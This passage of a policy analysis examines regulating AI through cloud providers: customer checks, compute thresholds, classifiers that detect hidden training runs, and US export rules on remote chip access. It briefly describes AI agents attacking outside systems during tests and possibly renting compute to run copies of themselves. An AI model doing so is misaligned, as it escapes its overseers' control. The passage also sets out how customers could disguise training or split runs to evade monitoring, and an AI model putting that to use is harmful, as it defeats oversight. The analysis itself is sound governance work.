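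Lawmakers have good reasons to start with developers, which are few and know their models best. But rules on developers are weakest after a developer releases a model, when other companies change it and run it on hardware the developer doesn't control.

#### How financial supervisors treat clouds

European financial regulators supervise cloud providers directly. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, they can designate a technology supplier as critical if its failure could disrupt the financial system. They designated 19 companies in November 2025, including the European businesses of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

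Supervisors can demand information from these companies, inspect their premises and recommend changes. If a company doesn't cooperate with an information request or an inspection, supervisors can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. The recommendations aren't binding, but a national authority can, as a last resort, make a bank stop using the service.

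DORA covers whether a bank's systems keep working. It doesn't require AWS to check whether the bank is laundering money, and the bank remains responsible for its own compliance. DORA would be a good model for the securing role, because AI developers, like banks, depend on a few clouds to protect valuable systems. It is less useful as a guide to verifying customers or cutting them off, because the cloud would have to look for wrongdoing by its own paying customers.

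### One harmful model, four companies

Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight model, which anyone can copy and run. It rents eight H100s from a specialised cloud for two days to fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, on its own data. This costs about $1,600 at the median on-demand price. The start-up then sells clinics a tool that suggests drug doses. Fine-tuning has made the model less likely to warn about dangerous doses, but nobody at the start-up notices, and a patient is harmed.

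The chip maker sold those GPUs long before the start-up rented them and could not have known about the tool or stopped it. The cloud provider saw eight busy GPUs for two days, then steady internet traffic once the clinics began using the tool. Many harmless customers would look the same. The provider could have closed the account at any time but had no reason to until somebody complained.

The model's original developer could have known about the general danger, since the Llama 2 experiment dates from 2023, but not about this particular tool. It could have warned users that fine-tuning may damage safeguards and published tests for them to repeat. The only sure way to prevent such cases was to keep the weights private, which would also have prevented every useful adaptation.

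A duty to test belongs with the remaining company, the start-up. It knew that clinics would rely on the tool, could have asked the model about the same dangerous doses before and after fine-tuning, and could have withdrawn the tool in an afternoon. EU law would put the duty in roughly the same place, because a tool that suggests drug doses would probably count as high-risk, with the start-up as its provider.

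However, the start-up would not become the provider of a general-purpose model. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, becoming one generally takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. Eight H100s running for two days at 30% of their peak speed perform about 4 × 10²⁰ operations. If training the original model took 10²⁵ operations, the start-up would need about 8,000 times as much compute to reach the threshold.

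The patient may also be able to claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, applies this strict liability to software and to defective components, as *Law at the Speed of AI* notes. The patient would still have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. If fine-tuning created the defect, the claim is much stronger against the start-up than against the original developer.

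The answer changes if the harm is deliberate. Fraudsters who rent the same eight GPUs and remove the model's safeguards so that it will write scam messages would ignore a duty to test it. The cloud provider is then the most useful company in the chain, because its payment records may show who the fraudsters are and it can cut them off as soon as a victim or the police report them. Ansari similarly finds that fine-tuning can remove the controls inside a model, while controls on the platform may survive.

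Even then, the cloud provider would probably act only after the first victims had lost money, and the fraudsters could move their copy of the model to another provider the next day. Rules for cloud providers can make this kind of misuse easier to trace and interrupt, but they are unlikely to prevent it.

### Problems with using clouds to enforce rules

Being cut off from compute can ruin a developer, so it matters who makes that decision. Sastry and colleagues don't want cloud providers to decide who gets access, because a provider earns money from every customer it keeps. But if regulators fined providers for every offender they missed and not for wrongly closing accounts, providers would close too many.

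The paper argues that public rules should determine who loses access and that the provider should only carry out the decision, much as technology companies already shut down illegal drug markets online. Banks and airlines similarly check customers and turn some away. This arrangement is fair as long as customers can appeal quickly, because a start-up may go out of business before it wins a six-month appeal.

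Privacy is harder to protect. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* cites the objection that identity checks by cloud providers conflict with privacy law, and doubts that monitoring customers' activity would be legally and commercially viable at the necessary scale. *Governing Through the Cloud* would limit checks to the few companies able to develop or deploy frontier models, and suggests that providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. These limits would protect most customers' privacy, but providers would never check the fraudsters with eight GPUs.

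#### Supervising a partner or a rival

A cloud provider may have reasons to be lenient with a developer. If AWS found that Anthropic had broken a reporting rule, enforcing it could reduce Amazon's cloud revenue and the value of its Anthropic shares. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports.

The provider may also have reasons to be too strict. AWS, for example, has its own model that competes with Claude. If AWS had to verify other developers' training runs, it would learn when their next models might appear and how much compute they had used. It could also delay a competitor by asking for more paperwork, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was being cautious or sabotaging a rival.

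The paper suggests outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, licences for compute providers and perhaps limits on the closest partnerships. An independent auditor who reads the records and reports to the regulator would deal with much of the problem, because AWS's commercial staff would never need to see the records. This would not help if the auditor depended on the cloud provider for its income, so the regulator should choose the auditor.

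#### Developers with their own chips

Some developers own or directly control the accelerators they use, as xAI did when it set up Colossus, so no outside provider could notice a forbidden training run. A rule that applied only to rented chips would also encourage the largest developers to buy their own. *Governing Through the Cloud* would therefore apply the same duties to anyone who controls enough compute, whether or not they rent it out. It also suggests direct inspections, since a company can't credibly supervise itself.

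This closes the legal gap, but it weakens the argument for regulating through clouds. Much of their appeal is that they are separate from the developer and already hold the records. A developer with its own site has no separate provider, so the regulator needs inspectors who understand large clusters. Once it has them, it could also send them to the big clouds' customers.

#### Relying on a concentrated market

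Overseeing AI development through cloud providers is easier when there are few of them. Before the 2023 executive order, the newsletter Interconnected contrasted more than 4,000 American banks with the handful of clouds that mattered for AI. If providers had to check any customer who rented 10,000 or more accelerators, a developer who wanted 50,000 without being noticed would have to split them among at least six clouds. It couldn't do this if only five clouds had enough accelerators to spare. With 50 such clouds it would have plenty of choice, although training across several clouds is slow and awkward because the chips need to exchange data constantly.

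Breaking up the largest clouds, or helping many small ones to grow, would therefore make this kind of oversight harder. The lower egress fees and direct links between data centres that the UK's competition authority has obtained would also make it harder. They help customers use several clouds, but would make it easier for a dishonest customer to divide up its work or switch providers after losing an account.

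Easier oversight is a weak reason to protect the hyperscalers from competition. Customers pay for market power now, while most of the oversight that might benefit from it is still only proposed. A government that relies on three companies to enforce its rules may also hesitate to act against them. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) similarly warns that the high stakes in a concentrated market of model developers encourage lobbying and regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant for it. Oversight doesn't seem to require concentration anyway, since thousands of banks check their customers under common rules, although spreading the work across so many companies costs more.

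Those costs could increase concentration, as Interconnected also warned. If every cloud needed a compliance team costing $2 million a year, a provider with $50 million of revenue would spend 4% of it on the team. For AWS, with about $44 billion of cloud revenue in a quarter, the cost would be negligible. Exempting small providers would solve this, but customers with something to hide would then know which providers to use. A better rule would base the duty on how much compute each customer rents. A small cloud with no very large customers would then have little to do, and one that signed a 10,000-accelerator contract could afford the check.

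Regulators would also have to combine information from competing clouds to catch a customer that splits its work among them. If AWS and Microsoft compared customer lists directly, they would be sharing commercial secrets, and competition law might stop them. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes how fear of antitrust cases may already discourage AI developers from cooperating on safety. Each cloud could instead report its largest customers to the regulator, which would compare the lists.

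## Requiring cloud providers to check customers and workloads

A know-your-customer check requires a provider to establish who its customer is, and who owns it, before or during service. Banks have long made such checks to catch money laundering. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed the same checks for cloud providers that rent out enough compute to train the most capable models. The provider would also need to work out how much compute each customer uses and roughly what for.

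### The procedure

| Step | What providers already hold | What they would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer and its owners | Name, billing address, payment details, internet addresses | Proof of incorporation, directors, owners, stated purpose, checks against official registers |
| Meter use | Type and number of chips, hours rented | One total across all of a customer's accounts and subsidiaries, converted into operations |
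| Compare with a threshold | Usage totals for billing | Warnings as a customer gets close |
| Classify the workload | Power draw and network traffic; at some providers, how busy each chip is | The customer's own declaration and a tested way to check it |
| Keep records | Billing and security logs | A common format and a fixed retention period |
| Report | Channels for court orders and fraud cases | A government office able to read the reports |
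| Suspend service if ordered | Control over every account | Rules on who can give the order, and an appeal |

The middle column is based mostly on *Governing Through the Cloud*, which draws on published privacy policies and on interviews with six providers in 2023 and 2024. Providers can rely more on billing records than on what customers say about themselves, because a customer can fake much of that information but can hardly alter the number of chips and hours on its bill.

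For this reason, Egan and Heim would have cloud providers collect much more identity information than they normally do. The provider would collect the name, date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number of every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who holds at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it. It would also ask who will use the chips if the customer sublets them. Some answers, such as an unclear source of funds or a request for far more compute than today's leading models needed, would trigger a report to the government.

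### Converting a threshold into chip-hours

Laws express thresholds in operations, while a cloud's meter counts chips and hours. To convert one into the other, the provider needs the chip's top speed and its utilisation, the share of that speed a real job achieves. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour

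10²⁶ ÷ (1.44 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, and a run of 10²⁵ takes a tenth as many. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment to the US Commerce Department, gives the same number of chip-hours for the larger run, using 48,000 chips over 60 days. It estimates the cost at $350 million or more, at $5 per chip-hour. At the March 2026 price for one-year contracts, the run would cost about $163 million. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimates that the run would need 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, but about 38,000 would be enough at that utilisation.

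Newer chips need far fewer hours. The next table uses Nvidia's advertised speeds and keeps utilisation at 40%.

| Chip and number format | Operations per second | Chip-hours for 10²⁶ | Chips for 90 days, 10²⁶ | Chips for 90 days, 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 69 million | 32,000 | 3,200 |
| B200, 16-bit | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 31 million | 14,300 | 1,430 |
| B200, 8-bit | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 15 million | 7,100 | 710 |
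| Rubin, 4-bit | 35 × 10¹⁵ | 2 million | 920 | 92 |

The Rubin row is an extreme case, since a developer would struggle to run a whole training job in 4-bit arithmetic at that utilisation. But the two B200 rows show a practical problem, which is that a chip works faster when each number has fewer bits, and the bill doesn't show which format the customer used. A provider that assumes 16-bit arithmetic would expect a B200 customer to reach 10²⁶ operations after 31 million chip-hours, but an 8-bit run would need only half as many.

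Heim and Egan suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer using 32,000 H100s around the clock would trigger them on days 45 and 72, which leaves time to finish the identity check. For the 8-bit customer on B200s, the first warning would arrive just as the run crossed the threshold.

The provider could assume 100% utilisation instead of estimating it. The trigger for 16-bit work on H100s would then fall to 28 million chip-hours, and no customer could cross the threshold unnoticed. However, a customer at 40% utilisation would set off the trigger on day 36, after performing less than half the operations needed to reach the threshold.

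Each of these totals is the most compute that any single job could have used. It doesn't show that the customer trained a large model, since a company could use 32,000 H100s for 90 days to answer users' questions or to train 20 small models. The provider still has to find out what kind of work the chips were doing.

### Telling training from inference

Inference means running a finished model. In training, the chips process a batch of data, calculate how each of the model's weights should change, exchange the results and update the weights, then repeat the process with the next batch. Calculating the changes, which inference doesn't require, takes about twice as much computation as processing the data.

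A provider can see these differences without opening the customer's files. Heim and Egan note that training produces heavy traffic between many chips, in a pattern that repeats across the cluster, while the internet traffic from inference goes to many different addresses and often slows down at night.

*Governing Through the Cloud* describes how a provider could use such signs to check what its customers are running. The provider would run known jobs on each type of large cluster it rents out, record their power use and traffic, and use the data to train a classifier, a program that sorts new jobs into categories. Customers would declare what they were doing, and the provider would look more closely when the classifier's result was uncertain or didn't match the declaration. Earlier classifiers had reached 95% accuracy at a different task, telling types of AI model apart, using data from a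 supercomputer at MIT. The paper warns that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Three experiments in 2026 tested the harder case, in which someone tries to disguise training as something else. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine GPU models. Over five rounds, they invented new disguises and retrained the classifier to recognise them.

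In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip and sampled the current ten million times a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for signs of training in the power supply of a whole building, where training cycles cause a ripple about once a second.

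| Experiment | Main result | Hardest disguises | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% correct; 3.06% of other work wrongly flagged | 43–87% detected | At most eight GPUs per job |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% correct | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule | One GPU |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% of runs caught over a day, with 0.1% false alarms | Simulated data |

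Rahman and Tajdari got their worst results when they tested the newest version of their classifier on unfamiliar disguises built with inside knowledge of an earlier version. Disguised jobs spread over several GPUs were much easier to catch because the chips have to communicate, and detection rates were 99.6% or better. That is encouraging for detecting large training runs, although a test on eight GPUs is much smaller than a run on 32,000.

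A larger share of the classifier's alarms would also be false in a real cloud. Most of Rahman and Tajdari's jobs were training jobs, so about 97% of the alarms were right. If only 10 of a cloud's 1,000 large jobs were training, the same error rates would produce about 30 false alarms, and only a quarter of all alarms would be right. The classifier also classified windows of about 30 seconds, and a job that runs all day contains about 2,880 of them. A provider would need to combine results from many windows, as Kimpson and colleagues did, before accusing anyone.

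Disguising a training run also makes it slower or more compute-intensive. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. The only one that evaded Kimpson and colleagues' detector required 93% to 267% more compute to train a small model equally well. If the same increase applied to a run costing $163 million, hiding it would add between $150 million and $435 million. A government might pay that, but few companies would. The detector looks for a regular cycle, so it also wrongly flags other work with a similar rhythm.

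A cloud provider can usually trust readings from its own machines, because the customer controls only the software it runs on them. Customers who rent bare machines control more of the software, so the provider may have little more than network and power data. A developer that owns its chips could forge the readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that current GPUs offer few measurements an outsider could rely on. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests meters in a protected part of the chip, or readings from network switches. An inspector could also use their own power meter, which would not depend on the developer's readings or require new chips.

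### From proposal to revoked order

The United States came close to requiring several of these steps in 2024, but none of the four measures below binds a cloud provider today.

| Measure | Which customers it covered | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's proposal, October 2023 | Anyone above a compute threshold | Never adopted as a whole |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Foreign customers training very large models | Revoked in January 2025 |
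| Commerce Department's proposed rule, January 2024 | All foreign customers, with extra reports on large training runs | Not in force |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Anyone renting enough compute to train a very large model | Vetoed in September 2024 |

Egan and Heim wanted a threshold set at about the compute used for GPT-4 and regularly reviewed by the government. The executive order came out the same month and set its first threshold higher, at 10²⁶ operations. It also required companies to report any cluster with fast internal connections that was capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, which is 100,000 H100s at full speed. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. A cluster half that size would take 58 days, which is still practical, and its owner would not have had to report it.

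The Commerce Department published its proposed rule on 29 January 2024. It would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and its beneficial owners, and to report foreign customers who trained very large models. The department could also have ordered a provider to limit or cut off service, but only in response to malicious hacking. *Governing Through the Cloud* points out that the department could not have used this power to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might become dangerous later.

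Commerce had not made the rule final when President Trump revoked the order a year later, and no final version seems to have followed. The revocation removed the legal basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks rest on an older order against foreign hackers, which Trump signed in January 2021, so his administration could revive them without a new law. The government can also reach foreign customers through export controls, which include the November 2026 rule on remote access.

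SB 1047 was broader in that it treated American and foreign customers alike. Its duties applied to operators of clusters as large as those the executive order covered. An operator would have had to identify each customer, record their payment details and business purpose, assess whether they intended to train a covered model, log who connected and when, and keep its records for seven years. It would also have had to be able to shut down customers' machines.

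The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Because costs have fallen, a model trained in 2026 could pass the first threshold but not the second, and so would not have been covered. An 8-bit training run of 10²⁶ operations on B200s takes about 15 million chip-hours, which comes to about $77 million at $5 an hour. In his veto message, Governor Newsom criticised the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models and warned that smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

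### Objections and costs

The industry objected mainly to the plan to identify every foreign customer, including those who rent a single ordinary server. In 2023 the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of executives that advises the US president, argued that such checks would do little against hackers, intrude on privacy and make American clouds less competitive. These are serious objections to the Commerce rule, because a hacker can use a stolen identity and an honest customer who dislikes handing over documents can choose a provider in another country.

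They apply much less to a check that starts at 10²⁶ operations. In 2023 Heim and Egan counted fewer than a dozen organisations that trained models at that scale. They also noted that a customer wanting more than 512 accelerators usually had to negotiate with the provider anyway. Providers disagreed about the checks. Microsoft called for know-your-customer checks on advanced AI compute in 2023, before the government proposed any.

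Warnings about the cost of such checks usually draw on banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. But banks have to check every customer and report cash transactions above $10,000, while a high threshold would limit cloud providers' checks to very large customers. Suppose that a basic identity check costs $20 and a thorough investigation of a company costs $100,000. Checking a million foreign accounts would cost $20 million, and investigating 20 very large customers would cost $2 million. These prices are invented, but a high threshold would cost less unless thorough investigations were extremely expensive.

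Banking also shows that companies may ignore reporting rules that regulators don't enforce. American regulators and banks both largely ignored the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. More customers then began splitting their deposits to stay below the reporting limit, a practice known as structuring.

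### Ways around the checks

#### Several providers

A developer could do the same with compute. Suppose it trains a model on 32,000 rented H100s at one cloud provider for 30 days, then moves the partly trained model to a second provider and later to a third, renting the same amount each time. Each provider counts about 23 million chip-hours, a third of the threshold, which is too little to trigger even the 50% warning. *Governing Through the Cloud* therefore recommends tracking how fast a customer computes as well as the total. Each provider can see 32,000 linked chips running at once, and that is enough reason to ask the customer questions.

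Splitting a training run across several clouds at once is harder to detect. The paper argued in 2024 that a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each share below a threshold set above the largest existing models, and that few providers could supply enough chips. Faster chips have weakened this argument. If an 8-bit run on B200s were split into ten equal parts, each would need only about 710 chips, an ordinary order for a specialised cloud. Slow connections between the sites would still seriously hamper the run.

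Heim and Egan suggest that cloud providers compare their customers near the threshold using private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the others. They also suggest that the government collect totals for each region every six months. A sudden rise in medium-sized rentals could then prompt a closer look, even if no single customer stood out.

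#### Shell companies and resellers

Comparing lists doesn't help if the same developer appears under ten names. Beneficial-ownership checks are meant to catch this, but if five partners each owned 20% of a company, all would fall below the 25% threshold, and the provider would have to work out which of them controlled it. Heim and Egan expected ownership information to become easy to obtain through a US reporting requirement that took effect in January 2024. The Treasury exempted American companies from that requirement in March 2025, so cloud providers would have to rely more on what customers chose to tell them.

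When GPUs are rented through a reseller, their owner may not know who is using them, even when everyone is honest. SpaceX knows that Google rents GPUs from it, but may not know which Google Cloud customer is using them. A rule would have to require the company that deals with the final user to check that user and keep the result for the chip's owner or the regulator. The Commerce proposal tried to do this for foreign resellers. A reseller outside American jurisdiction might refuse, and the American provider would then have to decide whether to stop supplying it.

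#### Cheaper training

Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in two years, which about 8,000 H100s could perform in 90 days. To keep covering such models, the government would have to lower the threshold, which would bring in more customers with harmless projects.

The executive order had already set a much lower limit of 10²³ operations for developers of models trained mainly on biological data. That is about 69,000 chip-hours, or 32 H100s for 90 days. If cloud providers had to check everyone who rented that much, their checks would cover ordinary start-ups and university laboratories, and the objections about cost and privacy would become much stronger.

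#### Heavy use after training

Developers increasingly improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, so the workload looks like inference with weight updates in between. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that as training and inference come to resemble each other, the line between them may stop being a reliable basis for rules.

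As Ansari notes, training thresholds also leave out the compute used to run a finished model. A provider could instead look for unusually heavy inference. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* describes a customer using a model to search code for security flaws, and says this work would probably not stand out from other heavy use. A legitimate security company would look the same, and a busy research laboratory might too. Without reading prompts, the provider could report little more than how much compute the customer used.

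#### AI agents

In 2023, Egan and Heim raised the possibility that an AI system might try to rent its own compute, for example to run copies of itself. They wanted providers to verify that every customer was a real legal entity. This might stop an AI system from opening an account in its own name, but not from using an account that already belonged to someone else.

The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents attacked outside systems during tests, were of the second kind. The agents belonged to well-known developers, whose identity no cloud provider would have questioned. The incidents don't seem to have led to a prominent proposal for cloud monitoring, and the main federal bill still places its duties on developers. To catch an agent misbehaving on its developer's own account, a provider would have to watch for signs such as unexpected outgoing connections. That is closer to ordinary security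 monitoring than to a know-your-customer check, and it would not involve a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

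## Controlling foreign access to rented chips

US export controls require some cloud providers to find out who rents their chips. Since 19 November 2026, a data centre outside the United States may need a licence to rent large numbers of advanced accelerators to Chinese companies, and anyone selling it chips must first ask about its customers. The US government wants to stop companies from renting chips they are not allowed to buy.

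### A law written for goods

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of sensitive products. Its rules apply when somebody sends an item out of the United States (an export), sends it from one foreign country to another (a reexport), or changes its user or use within a foreign country (an in-country transfer). Items include software and technical information, so emailing a chip design from the United States to Shanghai is an export.

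Renting a chip fits none of these well. If a company in Shanghai logs in to a GPU in Singapore, the GPU stays where it is while the company sends in data and gets back results. For years BIS did not treat this as an export. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the agency concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its rules, and confirmed this view in 2014.

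The gap became important once the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. According to BIS's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*, two further rules reinforced those controls a year later. Exporters then needed a licence to send the chips to a third country "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau, so a Chinese company couldn't have GPUs delivered to its Singapore branch without one. But National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the 2023 rule didn't expressly cover a Singapore company that bought the GPUs itself and rented them to Chinese customers.

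### Renting across the border

Chinese demand moved to data centres in neighbouring countries. National Law Review notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the ten largest importers of AI chips, far above what the size of their economies would suggest. Import figures can't show how much of this capacity Chinese companies rented, because American cloud providers also build data centres in the region.

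Individual cases are better evidence, though most come from press reports. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a data centre in Jakarta. This was legal under the usual reading of the law at the time. According to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, B300s more recently turned up in a data centre used by the state-owned operator China Telecom. Their presence alone doesn't show whether China Telecom was renting the chips or someone had shipped them unlawfully.

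*US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia hardware. If they are right, that would probably have broken the older rules as well. A company that can legally rent chips has less reason to smuggle them, so closing the rental route could make smuggling more attractive.

### The diffusion framework and its withdrawal

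The Biden administration tried to control where the chips went in the first place. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025, also restricted exports of the weights of certain advanced closed models. It required licences for chips worldwide, then set different terms for three groups of countries, which Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) sets out:

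- Companies in the United States and 18 allied countries could receive unlimited quantities, unless their headquarters or ultimate parent was in a prohibited country.
- Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and also Macau, would normally be refused.
- All other countries shared out a national allowance, by default 790 million units of processing performance, or about 50,000 H100s each.

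The allowance would have limited how much capacity a country such as Malaysia could build, regardless of who rented it. A Malaysian hospital and a Chinese developer would have competed for the same 50,000 GPUs. The approach was crude, but BIS could have enforced it without tracking every rental contract.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Shortly before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. BIS instead issued guidance warning that a company might need a licence if it knew that a model trained for Chinese customers would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS also told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The guidance left ordinary commercial rental largely unaffected.

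BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then loosened the policy on direct sales in January, changing the review of some chip exports to China from a presumption of refusal to a case-by-case decision. By late 2026 the government was willing to consider allowing sales of certain chips to China while it prepared to restrict the rental of similar ones elsewhere.

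### What the November rule requires

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public commented on it. Comments are due by 19 January 2027. It uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, for AI because an executive order replaced the older term.

The rule protects against access by companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the American list of countries under an arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries in all, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Chinese company's German subsidiary is covered because of its parent.

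Three separate tests can now apply to the same chips:

| | New data-centre control | 2023 control, as BIS now reads it | Licence for five countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A data centre gives covered companies access to more than 12 million units of processing performance | A covered company buys the chips, or rents more than half of a data centre's compute | Advanced chips go to, or change hands in, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil |
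| Where it applies | Any country except the United States | Any country except the United States | Those five countries |
| Main exception | Product and content recommendation systems, if the supplier reports them to BIS | None for small amounts of compute | Users with a US headquarters or ultimate parent, if the supplier reports monthly |

Under the first test, server builders and distributors, as well as chip makers, need a licence if they know that their hardware will go to such a data centre. If a data centre starts serving covered companies only later, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the change must get the licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, even though the chips stay in place.

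"Knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely. To show that it had no knowledge, a seller must collect information on how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. A seller that ships without a licence must also warn the recipient that a later change of use may require one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

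These checks cover more than the headquarters test seems to require. Suppose a start-up has its head office in Singapore, but a founder living in Shanghai owns 60% of it. It has no Chinese parent company, so on a literal reading the test doesn't cover it. The data centre must still report the founder's control, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) suggests that BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. A cautious seller will probably treat the start-up as Chinese.

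Data centres that already provided this much compute to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This grace period applies only to them, although Tom's Hardware gives 17 February as the date the whole rule takes effect. BIS will decide applications case by case.

The five-country licence is easier to apply because it depends on the destination rather than the tenants. Holland & Knight also lists a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for pre-approved companies, but BIS's summary lists only the five countries, so a buyer in the Emirates should check before relying on it. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to get around the ban on sales by having advanced chips made in foreign factories.

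### How much compute is 12 million?

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly its top speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Unlike a count of operations, TPP doesn't depend on which number format the customer uses. A B200's TPP is 36,000 in both 8-bit arithmetic (4,500 × 8) and 16-bit arithmetic (2,250 × 16).

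National Law Review has worked out how many chips it takes to cross the threshold:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s (GB200 NVL72) | 2,592,000 | 5 |

This is a low threshold. At the March 2026 price for one-year contracts, 758 H100s rent for about $1.3 million a month. They draw about one megawatt, a tenth of the level in the 2025 guidance. Running at 40% of their top speed, they perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days and would need more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ used in California's law. The rule therefore covers companies far below the frontier, including those that only run models. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that even the diffusion framework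 would have let companies export more than twice the threshold amount each year without a licence, under its allowance for low-volume orders.

Providers bill for use over time, but TPP measures only speed. A covered company that rents 800 H100s for a weekend has access to more than 12 million units of TPP, while one that rents 700 for a year does not, even though it gets far more computation from them. BIS should set a minimum rental duration in the final rule.

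The limit also applies separately to each data centre, or to each group of "linked" data centres that share work as a single system. A Chinese developer could therefore rent 300 B200s from each of four unconnected providers, 1,200 in total, while every provider stayed below the threshold. Chips split this way would be awkward to use for one big training run but would work well for answering users' questions.

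### Three cases under the rule

#### An American cloud, renting at home

If an American cloud provider rents 5,000 B200s in Virginia to a Chinese-owned company, the new control doesn't apply, even though the chips total 180 million TPP, 15 times the threshold. According to National Law Review, this is because nobody has exported the chips, and an in-country transfer has to take place in a foreign country. Other laws might still forbid the deal, for example if the provider knew that the customer was working on weapons.

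If the provider moved the same customer to its data centre in Frankfurt, the rule would apply. WilmerHale finds no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies. The United States itself may now be the simplest place for a Chinese developer to rent American chips legally. The distinction makes some sense because American authorities can inspect a site or order it to hand over records far more easily in Virginia than in Jakarta. But the developer gets the same computing power in both places, so people who mainly fear a more capable China will see a large gap in the rule.

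#### A Malaysian data centre

The outcome for a Malaysian operator depends mostly on when it got its chips and how many it rents out. Suppose it wants to buy 2,000 B200s and rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese-owned company. Its supplier needs a licence simply because the chips are going to Malaysia. The rental is a second reason, because 1,000 B200s have a TPP of 36 million, three times the threshold.

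If the Chinese tenant was already using the chips before 19 November, the operator has until 17 February to get its own licence. If the tenant starts later, the operator needs the licence before the service begins.

Smaller operators could misjudge their position. Suppose another Malaysian company owns 500 B200s and rents 300 to the same tenant. The rented chips total 10.8 million TPP, which is below the new threshold. But the tenant uses 60% of the data centre's compute, so exporting the chips for that purpose would have needed a licence under BIS's reading of the 2023 control. If the operator owned 1,000 B200s and still rented 300 to this tenant, it would be safer, because the tenant's share would be only 30%.

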